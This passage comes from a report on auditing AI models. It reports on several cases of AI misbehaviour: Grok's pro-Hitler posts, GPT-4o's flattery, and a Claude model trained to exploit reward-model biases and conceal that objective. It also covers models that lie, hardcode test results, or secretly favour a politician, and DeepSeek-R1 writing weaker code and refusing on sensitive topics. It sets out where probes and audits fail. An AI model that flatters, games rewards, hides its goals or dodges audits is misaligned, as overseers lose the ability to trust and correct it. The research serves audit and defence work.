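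xAI's ablations have a similar limit. If Grok stops praising Hitler when an instruction is gone, the instruction was necessary given everything else in the system at the time. Something else may have been necessary too. Most people who read that a bot should match the tone of a conversation and not mind causing offence would expect rudeness, not Nazism. Before xAI had revealed the old instructions, thezvi doubted that the published "politically incorrect" line could have caused the posts, and was confident that it would do nothing of the kind to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He thought that fine-tuning was the likeliest cause. Other suspects were the web sources that Grok consulted and the removal of warnings about trusting posts on X. He tested none of these ideas, but anyone with API access could add xAI's three lines to another company's model and see what it writes.

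Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, showed that a complete system prompt may not explain a model's behaviour at all. The model searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that its system prompt did not tell it to. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and had then looked for the company's (quoted in Willison, 2025). If xAI got this explanation from the model's chain of thought, it may not be the real reason.

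The main facts still missing from the two accounts sort as follows:

| Class | Grok | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The wording and author of the May change; the full input behind each July post; what xAI "improved" by 4 July | How much each reward signal counted; the A/B results; the testers' comments |
| Undiscovered | Whether the three lines would have had the same effect on Grok as it was in June | Whether the flattery would have appeared without the thumbs signal, the memory change or the fresher data |
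| Currently undiscoverable | A full account of how the network turned those lines and a user's post into praise for Hitler | A full account of how training altered the network to make it flatter |

The middle row is provisional, since either company may have run such tests and kept the results private. For GPT-4o, fully comparing the three named changes would mean training eight versions, one for each combination, which only someone with OpenAI's data and training code could do. Interpretability research might also identify some of the features active in the bad replies, which would be useful, though far from a full account.

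### What an auditor could have confirmed

Both companies had an interest in how these failures were explained. xAI's claim that the language model was not involved came three days after it had launched a new one. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist, antisemitic posts*, and he disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok into the posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reports that some of the Nazi references came unprompted. xAI's logs could settle this, but screenshots cannot, because messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, as thezvi points out.

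OpenAI's account is easier to believe, partly because a company inventing an excuse would be unlikely to admit something as embarrassing as overruling its own testers. The timing also supports the account, since the flattery began with the update and ended when OpenAI restored the old version. But the timing implicates only the update as a whole. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the role of the thumbs signal, and OpenAI could have admitted these mistakes while leaving out something worse.

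Outside-the-box access would have let an auditor check most of this without any progress in interpretability. At xAI, the auditor could have read the May instruction and the record of who added it. For July, the code history would have shown whether the old instructions entered at 11 pm on 7 July, and the logs would have shown what Grok received before its earlier antisemitic reply. Training records would have shown whether xAI had fine-tuned the model before Musk's announcement. With permission to run the bot under different prompts, the auditor could also have repeated the ablations on posts it chose.

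At OpenAI, the useful records would be the reward settings before and after the update, the A/B results, and the testers' original pre-launch comments. The comments matter most, because "slightly off" is OpenAI's later summary and the originals may have been blunter. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the trials look good. To check that promise, an auditor would need the testers' comments on later updates, including updates that drew no public complaints.

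## The auditing game: what teams found with and without access

OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o left open whether the model had learned one general tendency to please or many separate habits. Nobody knows which it learned, so an auditor could not check a guess. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, then challenged four teams of researchers to find it.

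### A model trained to please its grader

People are too slow to score every answer in reinforcement learning, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human judgements. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model with information about these mistakes could earn high scores by doing things its users dislike. Marks and colleagues set out to train a language model to do this, an objective they call reward-model sycophancy.

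The researchers began by inventing 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and penalizing answers that tell people to see a doctor. They had a language model write fake company memos, chat logs and paper abstracts that presented these biases as fact. Many of these documents cited a fictional Oxford study. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on the documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning, and left out the other five.

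Those five biases served as a check on whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits. If it had learned only those habits, it would have had no reason to exploit the other five, yet it exploited them far more often after the training than before. It also adopted biases that it first met in a prompt. After reading a fake news article claiming that reward models favored blocks of computer code, it put a code block into an answer about solar panels. It was less likely to adopt preferences that an article attributed to other judges, such as mathematicians. These results are good evidence of one general tendency. Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including ones outside its training. Under that definition, the evidence does not require a claim about what the model wants, the problem that Smith and colleagues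 found so hard.

The model's responses still sometimes revealed what it was doing. To stop this, the researchers made one of the 52 biases a severe penalty for responses acknowledging that such biases affect a model's behaviour. During reinforcement learning, they also used prompts designed to elicit these responses.

### Four teams and their access

The model's trainers used a strict information barrier to hide its objective from the four teams. They disclosed only the rough order of the training stages to the three teams with data. They also barred techniques that a real auditor could not use, such as comparing the supplied data with Anthropic's actual training data.

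The plan gave each team about a day to explore freely. The organisers would then point out one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and ask what caused it and what else had the same cause. This habit was one of the five biases left out of the later training, so the example answers contained no instance of it. To pass, a team had to attribute the behaviour to known reward-model biases and identify more than 90 per cent of them.

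| Team | Access | Main methods | Working hours to the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder, prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Black-box access through an API | Querying the model | Never found it, in over 14 | Over 70 |

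Teams 1, 2 and 3 passed. Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, had the access that the organisers thought an outside auditor would have. It never found the cause and identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours.

The supplied data included about 70,000 example answers, 10,000 high-scoring answers from reinforcement learning, and 4.5 million sequences of general text. The fake documents made up 0.01 per cent of the general text, or about 450 sequences. All three winning teams solved the game by finding these documents.

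### How the winners found the documents

One researcher on Team 1 finished in only 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. People interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most, and for one of these features those texts were the fake documents. The researcher worked in New York and finished before most colleagues in California were awake. The organisers had planned a single team, but they then split it into Teams 1 and 2.

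Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its quirks. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. The team also used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Finally, it described the quirks in a prompt, and the eighth most active feature led it to the documents.

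Team 3 won without sparse autoencoders. It had the weights too, but it only queried the model. It prefilled the model's answers with the opening of a private scratchpad, written as if the model were reminding itself what not to mention. Some of the hundreds of continuations referred to reward models or to an Oxford study, and searching the training data for either phrase would have turned up the fake documents about them. The team happened to find those documents moments earlier by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that the model generating them had used repeatedly. Marks and colleagues regard the repeated name as a flaw in their set-up, but the team had already planned the other searches, so it would almost certainly have won anyway.

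Team 4 came close at times, noticing for example that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Black-box access was enough in principle, because the model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 biases if someone asked about the study directly. But Team 4 did not know the study existed. It also could not rule out that someone had trained the model to show each quirk. The other teams could see from the training data that this was wrong for many of the quirks.

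### What the game cannot show

Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), states that training data access "proved crucial". The best evidence is the comparison between Teams 3 and 4, since both used the model only as a black box and only Team 3 had the data. But the teams also differed in size, background and hours worked, and only one team worked without the data. Another group of outsiders might have thought of the scratchpad trick and asked about the study.

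The organisers also withheld weights and data together, so no team had the weights without the data. We therefore cannot tell from the game whether an outsider with white-box access alone would have succeeded, which is the result we would most want for judging whether interpretability can make up for a developer's secrecy. The success of Teams 1 and 2 does not answer this question, because they trained their sparse autoencoders on the supplied data and read that data to work out what the features meant.

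The planted documents also made the task easier. A real objective would probably emerge from a mixture of training influences and might not appear in any document. In the game, the organisers had written the objective down and withheld it from Team 4. The game therefore shows how access can expose something a developer knows, but it is much weaker evidence about an objective the developer has not discovered.

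A later experiment has the same strength and weakness. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favour one politician. Fixed black-box tests found nothing unless the auditor knew who the politician was, but an AI monitor reading the training data could pick out planted examples.

### Testing the techniques one at a time

After the game, Marks and colleagues tried eight auditing techniques on the same model. They already knew the answer, so these tests show what a technique can reveal but not whether an auditor would have thought to use it in the right way.

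Team 1 may have won without extracting anything the model was hiding. When the researchers used Team 1's sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query, one of the fake documents came 20th out of millions. The search used a small separate model, not the model under audit. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have only matched one text about misbehaving AI with another. Keyword searches also worked for a few phrases, such as "concerning behavior", but usually failed for descriptions of the biases.

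Sparse autoencoders did succeed in some cases where semantic search failed. Searching the data for a recipe with misplaced chocolate returns more recipes, but while the model was writing such a recipe, features linked to the fake documents were active. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation. Of the million features in their autoencoder, 83 were active there in more than 90 of 100 ordinary chats, few enough for an auditor to read through in an afternoon. Two of the 83 concerned reward-model biases.

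Anthropic stated in its summary that turning these features on and off shows that they cause the behaviour. The paper's claim is more tentative. For some biases, strengthening the feature made the biased answer less likely, and the researchers could not explain why.

The black-box techniques varied widely in how often they worked. With the scratchpad prefill, 11 per cent of continuations mentioned reward models or training from human feedback, and 16 per cent described specific biased behaviours. When the model wrote both sides of the conversation, 1.2 per cent of transcripts revealed the biases. When it completed a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 per cent did. Adding random noise to the model's activations produced revealing answers less than 1 per cent of the time.

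An auditor can draw thousands of samples, so a clue that appears in even 1 per cent of them may be enough, provided the auditor recognises it. Team 3 missed brief mentions of the biases in some of its samples. Samples from an empty prompt also revealed the biases 2.4 per cent of the time, which seems very unlikely if the model had never been trained on documents describing them.

### The open replication

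In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model and released it with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They started from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it on the same fake documents. For the later stages, they used a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The new model also exploited biases left out of that training. They note that methods from the original game had by then informed audits of production models.

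After training against confessions, this model concealed its objective much better than the original. It almost never mentioned reward-model biases, even when the questioner used prefilling or already knew the objective. The third-person passages and invented user turns that had worked on the original model also failed. Marks and colleagues had suspected that their own training against confessions was too short, and the replication suggests that they were right. Auditors can rely on such techniques only if the model is bad at concealing its objective.

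Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the fake documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's turn, they found one that responded when the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population or recommending a film. It was also active on the fake documents. This result comes closer than anything in the original game to showing that white-box access could help someone who lacks the data.

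The researchers did not run a blind game, however, and say they do not know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. In the ordinary Llama model, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor without the fake documents would have seen a feature for technical writing become active during a film recommendation, and might have moved on.

### AuditBench: interpretability against better questions

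A person can play an auditing game only once, because they then know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor instead, which allowed them to run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it, as in the original game, and by training on conversations that demonstrated it. They combined each method with each of two kinds of training against confession, which produced 56 models.

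The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, another of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. Every audit had the same limit on how much the auditor could write before making ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The auditor never saw the training data, so the experiment comes close to the comparison missing from the original game.

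With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The most effective tool, which needed only black-box access, raised this to 58.0 per cent. A second AI model wrote varied text openings, the target completed them, and the auditor read the results. Similar help with invented user turns raised the success rate to 53.2 per cent, and with prefilling to 51.6 per cent. When the auditor had to write its own openings, these techniques did no better than chat, so most of the gain came from better prompts.

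Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On average, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession, the tools raised success from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

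A naturally arising objective is unlikely to come with thousands of documents describing it, so the models trained on conversations are probably the better guide to a real audit. But black-box tools helped little on those models either. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger confession training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. AuditBench is therefore poor evidence that outsiders can audit models without white-box access. It shows that in early 2026 neither black-box nor white-box auditing worked well when a model had learned to hide a behaviour nobody had described to it.

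The tools often produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use. One target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to programming-contest formats, a relevant clue, but the auditor asked general questions about coding puzzles and missed the cheating. Another tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest. The target then often confessed to faults it did not have, the auditor pursued them, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

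Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped. On a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the auditor's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8. Prefilling with help from the second model raised them to 15. A human expert or a more capable AI might learn more from the same autoencoder readings than Haiku 4.5 did.

How much white-box tools help also depends on the behaviour being audited. *AuditBench* covers many kinds of behaviour, but *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similar unevenness within a single field, in clinical models with planted biases. All three of its white-box tools helped an AI auditor uncover biases about race, but one of them, altering activations, reduced the auditor's recovery score for age biases by 0.21.

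### Secrets and false explanations

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) covers the narrower problem of whether an auditor can recover a fact that a model uses but denies knowing. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. The auditors were smaller AI models, on the assumption that overseers will often have to examine a system more capable than their own tools.

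When the auditors asked for the secret directly, prefilling and invented user turns recovered the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders and other white-box tools also beat a baseline in which the auditor saw only the exchange, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues convincingly attribute this smaller gain to the model's ability to refuse a question without using the secret, which may leave no trace of it in the activations. When the auditors asked directly for the secret word, hardly any method worked.

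In an earlier draft, the white-box tools looked far better at finding the secret word because the model's training data was so narrow that it left unnatural traces in the activations. The researchers fixed this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations. For the same reason, any test on a model with a planted secret may overstate how well interpretability tools work.

The winning methods also needed more access than "black-box" suggests. An ordinary chat customer cannot write the start of the model's answer or have it generate the user's next message, and Cywiński and colleagues count sampling from a half-written user turn as non-standard access. A regulator that settles for black-box access should insist on these options, since they require little from the developer and account for most of the black-box successes in these experiments.

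If a model explains itself honestly, there may be nothing left for a white-box tool to add. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put this mathematically. Let *D* be the decisions that an auditor has seen the model make, *V* the model's explanation, and *W* the reading from a white-box tool. The auditor must predict the model's decision *Y* on a new input *X*. If Acc is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information listed, then

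0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

*I* measures how much the reading reveals about the decision to someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. If *I* were 0.02 (an invented value), the tool could add at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and the tool adds nothing. The left-hand side means that extra information never hurts an ideal auditor. In AuditBench, extra information sometimes did hurt, so the loss came from how the auditor used its tools.

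Zhong and colleagues tested this on 720 small models. Each used a hidden decision tree to make yes-or-no decisions. The trees were like the 500 in Rotterdam's fraud model but had at most four questions on any path. Some models explained their true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. Every AI auditor saw the same ten decisions and had to predict 90 others.

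When the explanations were true, an auditor that read them did at least as well as any auditor with a white-box tool. When they were false or missing, the best white-box tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These tools measured how strongly each part of the input pushed the decision one way or the other. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, apparently because their features mostly described what was in the input, whether or not it affected the decision. The choice of tool clearly matters, but even the best tools helped only modestly against concealment, which is the reason for wanting white-box access.

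### Behaviours that nobody planted

All these experiments used models with something planted in them. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues instead looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary models, responding mostly to real users' prompts. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had misled it.

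The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools could help a model predict the effects of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools made its predictions more accurate, and the result held when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. All three tools had, however, helped in earlier games with planted behaviours.

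The readings usually included both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. One tool that writes descriptions stated the link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test excluded tools that alter activations, because using them could have come close to running the experiment itself. It also mostly covered ordinary mistakes and quirks, which a model has no reason to conceal, so interpretability might still do better at finding a hidden objective.

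Editing the prompt and counting the answers had identified plausible causes for thousands of behaviours, at about one to two dollars per behaviour. This method requires only black-box access. But each investigation began with behaviour that had already appeared in a sample of answers. Team 4 had seen plenty of the model's quirks and still could not work out what connected them.

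## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs: a 2026 experiment

In the auditing game, the organisers withheld the weights and the training data together, so the result does not show how much each mattered. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's resources separately and measured how well an automated audit did with each combination. AI companies resist opening their models to protect trade secrets and privacy. The paper illustrates this dispute with the restricted outside inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. If an auditor could do equally well with more queries or computing power instead of fuller access, companies and auditors would have room to negotiate.

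### How the experiment works

The experimenter first chooses what the auditor must find out, such as whether a reply is a lie, and how to measure success. A probe serves as the auditor. The experimenter trains it on cases with known answers, then tests it on cases it wasn't trained on.

The experiment varies three resources. Access, *ℓ*, is how much of the model's computation the probe receives, ranging from the output alone, to the numerical scores behind it, to the activations of one or more layers. Data, *n*, is the number of queries. Computing power, *p*, is the number of adjustable values in the probe, so it excludes the computation needed to run the audited model.

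The experimenter trains probes for every combination and records the best performance found, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). Combinations with the same *P* form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve connects a combination with a lot of access and little data to one with little access and a lot of data, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If extra data leaves *P* unchanged, it cannot make up for less access.

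Only someone who already has full access and the right answers can draw these curves, so the curves are useful for writing audit rules but not for conducting an audit. A better probe might achieve more with the same resources, so *P* is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

Two of the three tasks measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For lies, this is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies at 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair wrongly gets 0. AUROC measures only the ranking, so the auditor still has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm.

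### Fairness gaps and falsified answers

One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups, much as the reporters did in Rotterdam. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 tiny classifiers, each with five inputs, including group membership. The fairness gap was the difference between the groups' average predictions, which is zero when a classifier satisfies statistical parity.

The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's answers, and estimated the gap for classifiers it had not been trained on. Enlarging the probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Adding queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Giving the probe access to the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

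Only the outputs matter here, as with the Rotterdam parity tests. With four queries, two per group, the observed gap between the groups' rates of yes answers can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. With 100 queries, 50 per group, it can be any multiple of 0.02 up to 1. For this kind of question, a regulator could reasonably accept black-box access if it allowed enough queries.

Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In the falsification task, a dishonest developer answered a query by reporting the model's answer to a different input. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they picked a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probe evaluated one reported answer at a time.

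With only the bare yes or no, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of training queries, because a plausible "no" is the same whichever input produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, adding the score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input, which probably keeps more information about what the model was given, added 0.05. With all of these, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69, though it includes hopeless cases in which the probe had trained on a single query per classifier.

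A developer that falsifies an answer is withholding a fact, since it knows what it did. An auditor who could run the model would not need a probe, because it could repeat the query and compare answers. The hidden layers helped here because the simulated developer swapped the answer but supplied the real activations. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activations is harder than faking one answer, which is plausible, but they did not test a developer who tried. Detection also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitute answers without matching the model's confidence, the score behind the answer was enough for near-perfect detection.

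### Trading data for access in lie detection

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama lied that it was "actually a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probe never received the system prompt, and its training data did not include the test statements.

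The table gives the average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probe.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The word probabilities were eight numbers summarising the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. The single hidden layer, the one nearest the output, added about 0.13 when averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Computing power made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

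An auditor without access to hidden layers could raise its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.90 by collecting 3,000 transcripts instead of 100. An auditor with access to one layer would reach 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Extra data therefore made up for most of the missing access but not all of it, and access to the layer raised AUROC by 0.20 with 100 transcripts but only 0.08 with 3,000.

These averages hide large differences between models. On Mistral, more transcripts fully made up for the lack of access to a hidden layer: 3,000 transcripts without a layer gave 0.883, and 180 with one gave 0.884. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without a layer also gave 0.88, but 100 with one gave 0.98. A regulator that used one model to estimate how many transcripts can replace access to a hidden layer could be badly wrong about the next model.

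The experiment probably understates what an auditor can do without access to hidden layers. Each model had only about 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts for each, so the later transcripts mostly repeated statements the probe already had. Three thousand different statements might have been more useful. The probe also received only a compressed tally of the word fragments in the query and reply, which was hardly enough to establish that Bishkek is a city. A capable language model has that information from its training and could probably catch most of these lies from the text alone. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the strongest detector overall in Liars' Bench was a language model reading the transcript. The 0.13 therefore measures how much a hidden layer helped this probe, and a well-equipped auditor might gain less from one.

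### New kinds of lie

The results so far come from probes tested on the kind of lie they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie from the same collection. In the first, a user announced a harmful plan and asked whether the model knew the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely denied knowing it. In the second, the model picked a wrong option on such a question. In the third, it described its own character as the opposite of what it normally claimed, for example as selfish instead of supportive.

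With all six hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. The probes did best on false self-descriptions, at about 0.80, perhaps because the system prompt sometimes ordered those lies too. On wrong options, they were at chance for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More access lowered these two scores, which were 0.57 and 0.56 for probes given only the text and word probabilities. More training data also lowered the scores slightly on average for probes given a hidden layer, though it sometimes helped.

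A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples it is trained on. In this experiment, every lie followed an instruction to deceive, and the researchers recorded the activations with that instruction in the model's input. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise a model following an instruction to lie, which would be useless for detecting lies told without one. In that case, extra layers and transcripts would only make it better at recognising that the model is following such an instruction.

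Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues also found probes doing this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then supplied either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. On a set of such questions put to Llama, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful. These probes had apparently learned to track obedience, which usually goes along with truthfulness. The one exception failed completely on another of the researchers' tests.

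The wording of a reply can mislead in the same way. Al Zami and colleagues point out that nearly every lie by Llama in the false-denial set is a version of "I don't know". Flagging denials scores 0.916 at detecting these lies, without using any activations. On Qwen, the probes trained by Goyal and colleagues reached 0.87 on the full set but only 0.62 among replies that all denied knowledge. That subset has just 47 honest replies, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that the higher score depended a good deal on wording.

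An auditor in this position has the activations but does not know which pattern in them, if any, shows the model contradicting what it takes to be true. This is mechanistic opacity, and more layers of activations don't remove it. If researchers knew how a model represents its own beliefs, they could look for that representation directly instead of hoping that a probe finds it from examples. Whether a reply is an instructed lie about a city is therefore an undiscovered fact, but whether it is an unfamiliar kind of lie may be currently undiscoverable, even if the same activations contain the evidence.

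Research has made some progress on this without extra access. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included orders to answer wrongly, followed by both right and wrong answers, so that obedience and truth were no longer correlated. They tested it on models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and its AUROC was at least 0.90 on each of three models. They expect it still tracks other things that merely correlate with truth. Al Zami and colleagues tried to isolate knowledge by comparing a model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could. The resulting detector could tell false denials from identically worded honest ones on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent of honest answers, none of the six detectors they checked caught half the lies on any model.

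Lies that a model was trained to tell are harder to detect than lies it was instructed to tell. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, for which 0.5 is chance. One standard probe scored 0.85 on instructed lies but 0.52 on trained ones, and a probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Training probes on more varied data may help a great deal. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of many kinds and detected false denials of a hidden goal with an AUROC of up to 0.997. If that result holds up on other models, auditors will need only access to the model to discover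 some facts that looked undiscoverable.

### What the experiment leaves out

All the language models that Goyal and colleagues audited are open-weight, and the largest has 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to frontier developers' closed models. Detection does not necessarily get harder as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters and found that when models were instructed to lie, the lies of more capable models were easier to detect. They did not establish whether this also holds for lies that a model has learned in training.

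The experiment also tested no deeper access than activations. The probe could not change the weights or retrain the model, which an auditor with full white-box access could do. Nor did it include training records, internal documents or interviews with staff, which Goyal and colleagues would need a way to measure before adding them to their framework. The experiment therefore does not show how many more transcripts an auditor of GPT-4o would have needed to make up for not seeing OpenAI's reward settings or its testers' comments.

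The probes were also limited to fixed sets of queries, whereas a human auditor would choose each question based on the last answer. In *AuditBench*, better questions had helped more than any white-box tool. This is another reason to treat the scores for limited access as a minimum.

The most serious omission is spontaneous deception, since every lie in the experiment came from benchmarks in which models were instructed or provoked to lie. Cooney and colleagues explain that this is hard to fix because researchers know of no examples of highly capable models lying to protect their own goals. To label such a lie, researchers would also have to show what the model believed, which is the problem Smith and colleagues described. Showing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that an existing method can already detect.

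## Open models: what stays unexplained when the weights are public

The lie-detection researchers could read their models' activations without any company's permission because they used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi) all publish weights, so an outsider with enough hardware has white-box access to these models. The companies still generally keep the training data secret.

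A few developers publish almost everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute. Along with the weights, Ai2 released the data for every stage of training, the code, the training logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Such models are called fully open. Outsiders still can't read Ai2's meeting notes, but they get most of what outside-the-box access would provide.

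### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights, in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote insecure code more often when its prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike is an American security company and could gain customers from such a finding.

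CrowdStrike compiled 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and CrowdStrike added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs", alone or together. This made 121 versions of the prompt, including the plain one. R1 did every task five times with each version, which gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all. A second AI model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person then scored 85 of the answers by the same rules, and the second model had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of them.

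With the plain prompt, 19 per cent of the answers were vulnerable. The rate was 27.2 per cent when the prompt included a statement that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it amounts to about 20 more vulnerable answers out of 250. Even if the added phrases made no difference, one or two of the 120 altered prompts would probably have produced an increase that large by chance. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had a statistically significant effect, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Its list of phrases suggests that it combined each group with 12 settings, so it may well have 3,000 answers per group and much more reliable figures, but it did not publish those figures.

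R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. In some of these cases its chain of thought described the group as sensitive but still included a decision to help and a detailed plan, and the answer was then a one-line refusal. A user of DeepSeek's app could not have told whether the model had refused or a separate filter had blocked its answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without a filter, so it could conclude that the refusals came from the weights.

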